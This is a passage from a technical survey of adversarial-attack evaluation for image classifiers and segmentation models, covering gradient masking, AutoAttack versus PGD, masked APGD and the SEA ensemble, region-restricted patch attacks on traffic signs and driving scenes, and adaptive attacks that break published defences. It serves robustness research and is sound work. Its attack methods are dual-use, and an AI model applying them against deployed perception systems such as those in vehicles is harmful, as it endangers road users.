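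Yang and colleagues conclude that GAIR-AT masks gradients, meaning that the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero on images that are not really robust. They note that Hitaj and colleagues had already reported this in 2021. The table is evidence that cross-entropy attacks fail on this model, but it doesn't establish why. PGD lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, so the gradient can't be useless everywhere. APGD-DLR, the strongest attack in the row, also follows gradients through the network, so the gradients of the logits must lead to adversarial examples. The problem seems to be how cross-entropy combines them. A tester could check this by rescaling the logits, as Croce and Hein did with Atzmon's model. If APGD-CE then came close to 46%, the scale of the logits would be the likely cause.

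The table also doesn't prove that GAIR-AT always makes a model look better than it is. The effect depends on the data set. These are Yang and colleagues' results for GAIR-AT and for ordinary adversarial training:

| Data set | GAIR-AT, PGD-20 | GAIR-AT, AutoAttack | Ordinary, PGD-20 | Ordinary, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.27% | 46.41% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.55% | 24.19% | 32.27% | 28.66% |
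| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.29% | 38.26% | 59.05% | 47.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.25% | 85.00% | 87.43% | 87.19% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a reader relying on PGD would have preferred the less robust method. On the other two data sets, GAIR-AT did worse under both attacks. The original GAIR-AT model on RobustBench, which used extra training data and a different network, keeps 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. That is practically the same as Carmon's model, which has the same architecture and also used extra data. The 46% figure comes from the models Yang's team trained and may not apply to every use of the method.

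ARoW's accuracy under PGD is close to its accuracy under the stronger attacks, which suggests that its gradients are informative and that PGD didn't overestimate its robust accuracy by much. The true robust accuracy could still be below 55%, because every attack in the table may have missed the same adversarial examples.

Yang and colleagues also diagnose gradient masking in MART, another variant of adversarial training, but with weaker evidence. MART's accuracy is 56.30% under APGD and 51.87% under APGD-DLR, a gap of 4.4 points, which is not much larger than the gap for Rice's model. Square Attack leaves MART's accuracy at 58.59%, so it is less effective than APGD here, although it beat APGD on GAIR-AT.

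### Reporting practice in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report results for both PGD and AutoAttack and show why a third kind of test is often necessary. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) defends CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Its defence, MAC, leaves CLIP unchanged and works on each picture as it arrives. MAC makes a randomly altered copy, then changes both versions to move CLIP's internal representation of each away from where it started. The changes are larger if the picture seems to have been attacked. MAC then averages CLIP's scores for the two versions.

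They tested it on ten data sets with a budget of 4/255. The figures are average robust accuracies:

| Defence | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Attack adapted to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TTC, an earlier defence of the same type | 6.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.4% | 17.5% |

PGD and AutoAttack give very similar results on MAC, but this doesn't prove that the defence is robust. Kim and Um computed the PGD attack on the original CLIP, without the defence, so the attack didn't account for MAC. When they adapted the attack by using BPDA to compute gradients through the whole defence, MAC's accuracy fell by more than 27 points.

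AutoAttack is slightly weaker than PGD here, which is unusual. A plausible explanation is that AutoAttack can stop as soon as it finds a misclassified image, while PGD continues for all 100 steps. AutoAttack's image may therefore lie only just past the decision boundary, where a small change by MAC is enough to move it back across.

Kim and Um emphasise that MAC has the highest robust accuracy under the standard attacks and still beats TTC under the adapted one. Both statements are correct, but for a white-box attacker who knows about the defence, the relevant figure is 17.5%, which they also report. The table doesn't show how MAC compares with TTC against such an attacker, because nobody adapted the attack to TTC.

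Habibi and colleagues' classifier is harder to test because it is randomised. Averaged over five trained models, it classified 76.63% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the leading model on RobustBench. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the figures come from different versions of AutoAttack. Besides PGD, they ran Square Attack and tried adversarial examples made for a different network. These tests can reveal a blocked gradient, but none is designed specifically for the oscillating units the defence depends on. The 76.63% is therefore less certain than the 73.71%.

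### What a reader should expect to see stated

A robust accuracy means little without the conditions of the test. A paper should state at least these:

- **The norm and the budget.** Kim and Um's 4/255 is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and accuracy can change greatly between the two. On one of Grathwohl's randomised models, AutoAttack left 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255.
- **The number of iterations and, for PGD, the step size.** "PGD-20" specifies only the first of these.
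- **The loss, and whether the attack was targeted.** "APGD" alone specifies neither, and "APGD-DLR" can mean either the untargeted or the targeted version. On Kim and Wang's model that difference was worth 12 points.
- **The number of restarts.**
- **The number of test images.** With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. With 10,000 it is 0.5. Two defences that differ by one point on 1,000 images may well be equally good.
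- **The model that supplied the gradients.** If part of the defence was switched off while the attack was running, as in Kim and Um's PGD test, the result applies only to attackers who don't know about that part.

The standard version of AutoAttack has fixed iterations, losses and restarts, so a paper that names it doesn't need to list them. The paper still needs to state the norm, the budget, the number of images, and whether the attack went through the complete defence. If it used PGD instead, it needs to report the iterations, loss and restarts as well.

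## 2022 to 2026: masked APGD for chosen outputs and chosen image regions

The attacks described so far target one output, the label of a whole image, and can change any pixel. Some models give many outputs. A semantic segmentation model, for example, assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, so a 500 × 500 image has 250,000 outputs to attack. Some attackers can change only part of the picture, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. In both cases, a tester can add a mask to APGD.

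### What "MAPGD" can mean

MAPGD isn't a standard abbreviation, and no paper seems to have introduced an attack on image models under that name. *MAPGD* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the letters for Multi-Agent Prompt Gradient Descent, a method unrelated to APGD that improves prompts for large language models. Papers on masked attacks use other names, such as "masked PGD", "Mask-FGSM" and "APGD on the Mask-CE loss", so a reader who comes across "MAPGD" has to check what the mask applies to.

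An output mask selects the outputs that count in the loss. If m_a is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_a m_a\,L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\;y_a\big),$$

where f(x + δ)_a stands for the model's logits at pixel a of the changed image and y_a for the true class there. An input mask M selects the pixels that the attacker may change. The model then receives x + M ⊙ δ, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A targeted attack needs neither mask. It replaces the true classes with the ones the attacker wants and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

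In a street scene, an attacker with an output mask might change any pixel in the picture to make the model mislabel only the pedestrians. An attacker with an input mask might change only the pixels of a billboard. A targeted attacker might want the model to label everything "road". One attack can combine both masks with a target. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows a purely targeted attack that makes an ordinary model label a whole picture "grass" or "sky" with changes of at most 2/255.

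A masked attack can still change outputs outside the mask. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, studied models that can assign several labels to one image and found that attacks on a chosen set of labels often changed the others too. Adding a loss term to keep the other labels fixed weakened the attack, because the gradient of that term and the gradient of the attack loss pointed in nearly opposite directions. A tester should therefore add such a term only if the threat model requires the other outputs to stay the same.

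### Why summing the loss over all pixels fails

Running PGD on the sum of a segmentation model's per-pixel cross-entropy losses often leaves many pixels correctly classified, because the pixels that are already misclassified dominate the gradient.

As in classification, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y. It is 0.1 for a correct pixel with p_y = 0.9 and 0.99 for a wrong one with p_y = 0.01. The wrong pixel therefore influences the next step about ten times as much (if both logits respond equally to changes in the image), although the attacker has nothing left to gain from it. Croce and colleagues prove this for the whole gradient with respect to a pixel's K logits u:

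$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\mathrm{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

Both limits rise as p_y falls. Cross-entropy also has no maximum, so the attack can keep raising the sum by increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified, without changing any predicted label.

A classification attack doesn't have this problem because it succeeds as soon as its one output is wrong, whereas a segmentation attack has to change 100,000 or more predictions with one small change to the image.

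### Four ways to weight the pixels

The usual remedy is to give wrong pixels less weight. SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues published in 2022, does this according to a timetable. At iteration t of T, it multiplies the loss of each correct pixel by 1 − λ(t) and that of each wrong pixel by λ(t), with

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

At the first iteration, only correct pixels count. Halfway through, correct pixels have a weight of 0.75 and wrong pixels have a weight of 0.25, and by the end the weights are almost equal. The later iterations include the wrong pixels because a step that makes more pixels wrong can also make some wrong pixels correct again.

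The attack in *CosPGD* (2023) sets the weight from the model's confidence instead. It passes each logit through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and measures how closely the resulting vector points towards the true class:

$$w = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}.$$

For a two-class pixel with logits 2 for the true class and −1 for the other, the weight is 0.96. If the two logits swap, the pixel is misclassified and its weight drops to 0.29.

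Croce and colleagues proposed two further losses. One, masked cross-entropy (masked CE), uses an output mask that gives correct pixels a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, and the mask changes as the attack proceeds. Two papers from 2017 had already used such a mask, with a margin loss and in a targeted attack, but nobody had tried masked CE in an untargeted l-infinity attack.

Their other loss is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It has a maximum, and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

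$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y},$$

which goes to zero as p_y does. No explicit mask is necessary, since confidently wrong pixels fade out of the gradient by themselves.

The table shows the size of the slope with respect to the true class's logit for four pixels of a two-class model. The SegPGD columns are for a 100-iteration run.

| p_y of the pixel | Plain CE | SegPGD, iteration 51 | SegPGD, iteration 100 | Masked CE | JS |
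|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 |

Masked CE treats the third pixel, which is only just wrong, the same as the fourth, which is wrong by a wide margin. The third could easily become correct again on the next step, re-enter the mask, and keep switching between right and wrong for the rest of the run. JS gives this pixel the largest slope of the four, so the attack keeps pushing it away from the boundary.

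Croce's team suspect that this explains when each loss works best. Most of the broken pixels stay close to the boundary when the budget is small, so the loss still needs to include them. A large budget pushes them far past the boundary and they rarely return, so ignoring them barely weakens the attack.

### Masking the gradient but not the step-size rule

Masked CE causes a problem in APGD, which decides whether to halve its step size by checking if the loss has risen. When the attack makes the model misclassify a pixel, masked CE drops that pixel's loss from the sum, so the total loss can fall because the attack has made progress.

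Suppose a two-class model classifies all four pixels of an image correctly. With two classes, a pixel is correct as long as its cross-entropy is below log 2 ≈ 0.69.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Masked sum | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After the step | 0.9 (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 2.25 |

The step improved the attack by breaking one pixel and bringing the other three closer to the boundary, but the masked sum fell from 1.8 to 1.35. Breaking more pixels would lower the sum further. An APGD run that used this sum would count the step as a failure and keep the old image as its best point. When it next halved the step size, it would return to an image on which all four pixels are still classified correctly.

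Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. APGD still uses the full sum to count successful steps and choose its best point. In the example, the full sum rises to 2.25, so the step counts as a success and the new image becomes the best point. The next gradient comes only from pixels 2, 3 and 4. Without the mask, pixel 1 would have supplied about 35% of the total slope.

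Even with this repair, the full sum can rise while the number of wrong pixels falls. Suppose a later step lowers the loss of pixel 1 from 0.9 to 0.65 and raises the loss of each of the other three to 0.68. The full sum rises from 2.25 to 2.69, so APGD stores the image as its best so far, even though all four pixels are correct again. This isn't necessarily a bad choice, since the next step might make all four wrong. A tester who wants the lowest pixel accuracy can separately save the image with the most wrong pixels, much as the released APGD code for classifiers saves any misclassified image it finds.

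### The SEA ensemble

No single loss was best at every budget, so Croce's team combined three APGD runs, each with a different loss, into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). The losses are masked CE, a balanced version of masked CE, and JS.

The balanced version is there because researchers usually score segmentation models by mean intersection over union (mIoU) as well as by the share of correct pixels. For a class s, let N_s be the total number of its pixels, TP_s the number of them that the model finds, and FP_s the number of other pixels that it wrongly assigns to s. The intersection over union is

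$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

The mIoU is the average IoU over the classes, and it can't be higher than the average class accuracy. An attacker can lower that accuracy by weighting each pixel by 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of pixels in its class. A pixel from a class with 1,000 pixels then counts 1,000 times as much as one from a class with a million. The team took the counts from the training images to avoid using test-set information.

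Each run has 300 iterations and starts with a larger perturbation budget than the threat model's limit, ε. The attack runs for 90 iterations at 2ε, projects the result into a budget of 1.5ε, and runs for another 90. It then projects the result into the ε budget and runs for the last 120, so the final image is always within the limit. With ε = 8/255, the three budgets are 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255.

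Croce's team chose this schedule because ordinary APGD sometimes got stuck, whichever loss it used. Larger budgets did lower accuracy to zero, which suggested that the gradients were sound. The team compared the schedule against 300 iterations at a constant budget and against three restarts of 100 iterations. The shrinking budget gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, with the largest gains at 12/255. Going from 300 to 500 iterations lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points.

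They tested six models at three budgets each, on two photograph data sets, PASCAL-VOC (21 classes) and ADE20K (151 classes). One model had ordinary training. Another used DDC-AT, an adversarial training method for segmentation by Xu and colleagues. Three of the others used the team's own method, PIR-AT, which starts adversarial training from an image classifier that is already robust. The table gives selected results as pixel accuracy / mIoU in %, where lower values mean a stronger attack. UPerNet and Segmenter are types of segmentation network.

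| Model | Budget | SegPGD | CosPGD | Masked CE | JS | Balanced masked CE | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPerNet, VOC | 1/255 | 12.9 / 4.2 | 17.2 / 8.1 | 5.9 / 1.6 | 8.2 / 3.4 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 4.9 / 0.6 |
| DDC-AT, VOC | 2/255 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 7.1 / 3.9 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.8 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, VOC | 4/255 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
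| PIR-AT UPerNet, VOC | 8/255 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, VOC | 12/255 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 36.9 / 6.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| PIR-AT UPerNet, ADE20K | 8/255 | 28.5 / 7.4 | 37.6 / 9.9 | 28.5 / 6.6 | 28.5 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.3 | 26.4 / 4.9 |
| PIR-AT Segmenter, ADE20K | 8/255 | 38.5 / 8.6 | 41.7 / 9.7 | 36.2 / 8.5 | 34.2 / 7.7 | 37.8 / 5.6 | 33.3 / 5.4 |

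SEA had the lowest pixel accuracy in all 18 tests and the lowest mIoU in 17. In the third row, SegPGD's mIoU is 0.1 points lower. At most, SEA lowered accuracy by 17.2 points more than SegPGD and mIoU by 10.3 points more, both on the PIR-AT UPerNet for PASCAL-VOC at 12/255. DDC-AT, which its designers had presented as a defence, had no robustness even at 2/255.

These gains come partly from how the attacks were run. SEA uses 900 iterations in total, while SegPGD and CosPGD use 300 each. SegPGD and CosPGD also ran in PGD with a fixed step, while the three new losses ran in APGD with the shrinking budget. Neither attack had public code, so Croce's team wrote their own versions. They tuned the fixed step sizes at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the others. The largest gap therefore occurs at a budget where they had not tuned SegPGD and where the shrinking budget helps most.

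At 8/255, where they did tune it, masked CE alone beat SegPGD by only 0.2 points of accuracy on the PASCAL-VOC UPerNet and tied with it on the ADE20K UPerNet. The mask's advantage over SegPGD's weighting is therefore less certain than the advantage of the complete attack. The evidence is stronger for mIoU, where the balanced loss beat SegPGD by 2 to 3 points on all three PIR-AT models at 8/255.

Croce's team also compared masked APGD with ALMA prox, an attack by Rony and colleagues that searches for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. In a test on 160 images with an adversarially trained model, masked APGD reached that threshold for every image at a budget of 32/255. ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images, even though it used 500 iterations and masked APGD used 300.

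Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box part, so a defence that masks gradients could score too high. The team checked for this by testing adversarial images made for one model on another. On the Segmenter at 8/255, images made for a different adversarially trained model left accuracy at 63.1%, far above the 33.3% left by SEA, so this test gave no sign of gradient masking.

### How the choice of average changes the score

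For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps whichever of the three attacked versions of each image has the most wrong pixels. Choosing for mIoU is harder because the score depends on pixel counts across the whole test set, so changing the attack on one image changes both the numerator and the denominator. Croce and colleagues start with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. After five to ten rounds, no switch lowers it further, although a better combination may exist.

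Pooling pixels in this way can also make a model look more robust than it is on most images. Suppose two images each contain a bicycle, one covering 9,000 pixels and the other 100. Under attack, the model still correctly labels 8,100 pixels of the large bicycle but none of the small one, and it labels no other pixels as bicycle. The pooled IoU for bicycles is 8,100/9,100, or 89%. Averaging the per-image IoUs instead gives (90% + 0%)/2 = 45%.

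The same predictions therefore look about half as robust under an image-wise average. The difference is greatest when the attack destroys small objects first, which is serious for a car that has to notice a distant cyclist. Readers can't tell from pooled mIoU alone how many small objects the model has lost. The image-wise average is also more practical because an attacker can minimise it separately for each image, without searching over combinations.

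### Segmentation attacks in 2025

Later work hasn't settled how the weighting methods rank. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, CosPGD left more pixels correct than SegPGD in all 18 cases. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and object-detection models, reports that CosPGD lowered the mIoU of almost all its segmentation models to nearly zero. The tests used different models and implementations, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

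The benchmark also contains an example of an attack that stopped too early. After 20 iterations of PGD, the Mask2Former network looked slightly more robust than the others. After 40 iterations on ADE20K with a budget of 2/255, its mIoU was 0.35%, while a version of the SegFormer network still had 3.8%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust, and suggests that the masks in its attention layers are the reason.

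*RP-PGD* (AAAI 2025) refines the output mask by dividing pixels into three regions instead of only separating correct pixels from wrong ones. The regions are based on the pixels' position and how their predictions change during the attack. The attack concentrates on the "true region" and the "boundary region". For the true region, it adds a term that makes the internal features of different classes more alike, so the model has trouble telling them apart.

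Its designers want the attack mainly for adversarial training, but the evidence on training with weighted losses is mixed. According to *CosPGD*, a network trained on CosPGD images still made sensible predictions after 100 attack iterations, whereas one trained on SegPGD images predicted little more than a blob. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in training and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. They expected this of JS because its gradient vanishes on confidently wrong pixels, which an attack can ignore but training has to correct.

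### Restricting which pixels the attack may change

An input mask changes the set of allowed images. Inside the mask, each colour value may move by up to ε as before. Outside, it has to keep its original value:

$$S_M = \{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ if } M_i=1,\;\; x'_i=x_i \text{ if } M_i=0\}.$$

For masked PGD under the l-infinity norm, the update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_{S_M}\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,M\odot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

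APGD needs no other change. Its momentum formula combines the current image, the previous image and the next PGD point. All three equal the original image outside the mask, so their combination does too. The halving rule works as usual because the loss still includes every output.

With the l2 norm, the attack has to apply the mask before it divides the gradient by its length. Suppose the part of the gradient inside the mask has length 3 and the part outside has length 4, so the whole gradient has length 5. If the attack divides by 5 and then deletes the outside part, the remaining step is 60% as long as intended. For a small patch, it may be 1% as long. APGD can't correct this, because it can only halve its step size.

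Papers use the masked update to make adversarial patches and localised perturbations. An adversarial patch, like a sticker or poster in the real world, can take any colours, so ε covers the whole colour range and only the mask limits the attacker. A localised perturbation has a small ε as well as a mask, and reveals weaknesses to changes that no person would notice in the picture. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) uses the name "masked PGD", or mPGD, for any PGD attack that changes only a specific region.

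The same method works on data other than pixels. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share what their sensors detect. A separate network predicts the best mask, and PGD then changes the shared features within the masked region, projecting the changes back onto that region after each step. The attacker can make the other vehicles detect a nonexistent object or miss a real one.

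### How a badly chosen mask weakens the attack

An attacker with an input mask may fail because the model is robust or because the mask covers the wrong pixels. A simple calculation shows how large the second effect can be. If the attack moves every masked value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, the loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i:\,M_i=1} |g_i|,$$

where g_i is the gradient at value i. A mask therefore preserves about as large a share of the attack's initial strength as the share of total gradient magnitude that it covers.

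*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reports that in images of handwritten characters, the top 15% of pixels carried about 90% of the gradient magnitude. A mask on these pixels would keep about 90% of the first-order gain, compared with about 15% on average for a random 15% of pixels and about 10% for the other 85%. The experimenters limited their attack, Mask-FGSM, to the top 15%, partly because each gradient value was slow to measure on quantum hardware and the small values were mostly noise. They could use one mask for many images because the important pixels were in similar places, which is not the case for photographs taken from different angles.

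*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) builds the mask by running an attack first. This attack starts with zero noise over the whole sign and repeatedly updates the noise to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class. The mask keeps only the places where the noise passes a threshold, and a second attack perturbs the sign there. The result looks like graffiti or dirt. A high threshold makes the marks less conspicuous but leaves the second attack fewer pixels to change. The mask also depends on the chosen wrong class, so one that works well for "speed limit" may work poorly for "yield".

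Some masks are chosen for reasons other than attack strength. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection* (2022) perturbs photographs so that models can't recognise the place. Its "mask-guided multimodal PGD" attacks three networks together for 20 iterations at ε = 0.03. Some of its masks come from maps of the areas on which a network bases its answer, and others cover textured areas or regions that people are unlikely to look at. A weak attack with this last kind of mask doesn't show that the network is robust.

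Gradient masking makes these choices harder. When a defence has missing or random gradients, a gradient map doesn't show which pixels matter, so a mask based on it may be no better than a random one. A tester can check this by repeating the attack with random masks of the same size and with no mask. If the random masks work just as well, the gradient-based mask has no advantage over them.

Output masks can also fail if the tester computes the mask of correct pixels only once, on the clean image. Pixels that break later then stay in the loss and still dominate the gradient. Many segmentation benchmarks also leave out background pixels. Croce and colleagues consider this unrealistic for robustness tests, because a model should withstand attacks on pixels of every class. They instead trained their models with an extra background class, which lowered clean accuracy on the other classes by only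 0.2 points on ADE20K.

### Region-aware tests of driving models

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues combine both kinds of mask in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, published online in September 2025, to test how much a perturbation in one part of a street scene can damage predictions elsewhere. The input mask M marks the part that the attack may change, and a second mask F marks the pixels whose predictions the attack tries to break. The researchers measure accuracy separately inside and outside M. To compare regions of different difficulty, they divide each region's loss of accuracy by its clean accuracy. A fall from 90% to 60% outside M counts as an error of (90 − 60)/90, or 33%.

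They found that one attack isn't enough, since it may break some pixels and leave others alone that a different perturbation of the same region would have broken. Their test therefore repeats the attack:

1. Run the model on the clean image and set F to the pixels that it classifies correctly.
2. Attack the region M with a loss that counts only the pixels in F.
3. Record which of these pixels are now wrong and remove them from F.
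4. Attack again from the clean image with the smaller F, for up to N rounds in total (they used three or five in some of their tests).

The final score counts a pixel as broken if any round broke it. Suppose four pixels are correct at the start. The first round breaks pixels 1 and 2. The second round targets pixels 3 and 4 and breaks pixel 3, but pixels 1 and 2 stay correct. The recorded accuracy is 25%, although no single attacked image had more than two wrong pixels. SEA would have reported 50%, because it uses only one attacked image.

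The repeated test is better for finding out whether an attacker could hide one particular pedestrian, since that attacker can design the perturbation for that pedestrian's pixels. It exaggerates the damage an attacker could do to the whole scene at once, so its scores aren't comparable with SEA's, even on the same model.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 models on Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes, with budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. Transformer-based models coped well with natural disturbances in one region, such as local noise or bad weather, but were highly vulnerable to localised attacks. Convolutional models showed the reverse pattern. The team attributes the transformers' results to global attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other part. This helps a model fill in a damaged region from its surroundings, but it also lets an attack on a small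 region affect distant pixels.

In a convolutional network, information spreads across the image layer by layer, so a patch may have little or no influence on the prediction for a distant pixel. Attacking the patch won't change that prediction, but an attack closer to the pixel might. High accuracy outside the mask is therefore evidence of robustness only against attackers confined to the masked region.

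## 2020 to 2026: defences on which APGD gives the wrong answer

APGD follows the gradient of a loss through the model the tester gives it. If the gradient or the loss is a poor guide to adversarial examples, choosing the step size well doesn't help. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the defences to cover different ideas, before knowing which would break. Nearly all the original papers had already included an adaptive attack, but the team found every defence substantially less robust than claimed. The designers of twelve defences confirmed that the results were accurate.

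These are five of the CIFAR-10 cases:

| Defence | How it works | Change to the attack | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Each layer keeps only its k largest activations | Estimate a smoothed gradient from 20,000 nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many two-class models vote | Remove numerically fragile steps, attack one wrong class at a time | 57% | 5% |
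| Ensemble diversity | Several models trained to disagree | Larger steps, more steps, repeats, then a second attack | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averages predictions over blends with random other images | Average the gradient over the blends (EOT) | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | A detector for each class rejects suspicious images | Fool only the detector for the target class | 30% | 11% |

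None of these attacks needed a new technique. The original test of the ensemble used ten PGD steps of ε/10, just enough to move a colour value from the centre of its range to the edge. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. An automatic step size would have helped with the ensemble. In the fourth row, the model without mixup kept 42.5% accuracy, so mixup had added almost nothing to the adversarial training.

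Other defences required a different attack objective. "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change in an unusual way. It detects PGD images because PGD pushes them so far past the decision boundary that noise affects them less than it affects normal images. Running APGD longer on the usual loss would have pushed them even further. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. This lowered accuracy to 17%, or to 0% with EOT.

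### Why no fixed attack is enough

Tramèr's team concluded that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They called this an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". They therefore want designers to concentrate on attacks tailored to their own defences, and to use existing attacks only as a sanity check.

AutoAttack had come out the same year and tested four of the same thirteen defences. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. It also can't run directly on defences that reject images, because it needs a class label for every input.

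This doesn't contradict Croce and Hein, who had proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. A defence that fails it is broken, but one that passes may be broken too. The disagreement is about how strongly a pass suggests that a defence works. Two partial failures in four is a poor record, though the sample is tiny and Tramèr's team had picked the defences for their variety.

k-Winners-Take-All illustrates the difference between a bad score and a wrong one. AutoAttack left 18.50% on the version that RobustBench lists, which was enough to show that the defence was weak. One run of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack later lowered this to 7.40%. The 0.16% in the table comes from a different network with the same defence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On the defences that follow, the standard attacks were wrong by enough to change the verdict.

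### A front end that barely changes the image

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small convolutional denoiser called DnCNN in front of an already trained image classifier. A skip connection adds the original image back to the denoiser's output. They froze the classifier's weights and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch (one pass through the training images), with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Proper adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of epochs.

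Nothing in this design should block a gradient. The whole network is differentiable, and designers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow. The team also checked for numerical errors of the kind that underflow causes. Even so, the combined model resisted gradient attacks on every data set and classifier they tried:

| Classifier with front end | Clean | PGD | APGD and FAB-T | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
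|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

Perturbations were limited to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The samples were small (500 images for CIFAR, 200 for ImageNet), so the margins of error reach nine points, but the gaps are far larger. Ordinary PGD lowered the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 ResNet without the front end to 0%.

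Boytsov and colleagues documented the effect and didn't work out exactly how training produces it. A simple example shows how a nearly invisible change to an image can ruin the gradient. Write the front end as f(x) = x + r(x), where r is the small correction it makes. How much the front end alters the picture depends on the size of r, but its effect on the gradient depends on how fast r changes. For one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose that

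$$f(x) = x + 0.002\,\sin(2000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 4\cos(2000x).$$

The correction never exceeds 0.002, about half of one colour level, but the slope varies between −3 and 5 and is negative for about 42% of values of x. Wherever it is negative, a sign step moves the colour value the wrong way. This variation repeats within less than one colour level, so halving the step size a few times won't fix this.

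Because f(x) ≈ x, Boytsov's team could fix this by leaving out the front end and taking the classifier's gradient at the original image, a form of BPDA. Ten steps with five restarts were then enough to produce the results in the last column.

They also added the front end to a classifier that was already adversarially trained at 2/255. APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T together lowered the combined model's accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%. Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%, which is what the full AutoAttack would have reported. APGD searched well once it had a useful gradient. When they ran it on the classifier alone and gave the resulting images to the combined model, the model classified 15.2% of them correctly.

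### How randomness disables the backup attack

Without Square Attack, AutoAttack would have failed completely on the single models. Square Attack keeps a change to the image if the model's score gets worse, so it has to compare scores from different queries. Boytsov's team made that comparison unreliable by training three models and picking one at random for each query, so the score changes between queries even if the image doesn't.

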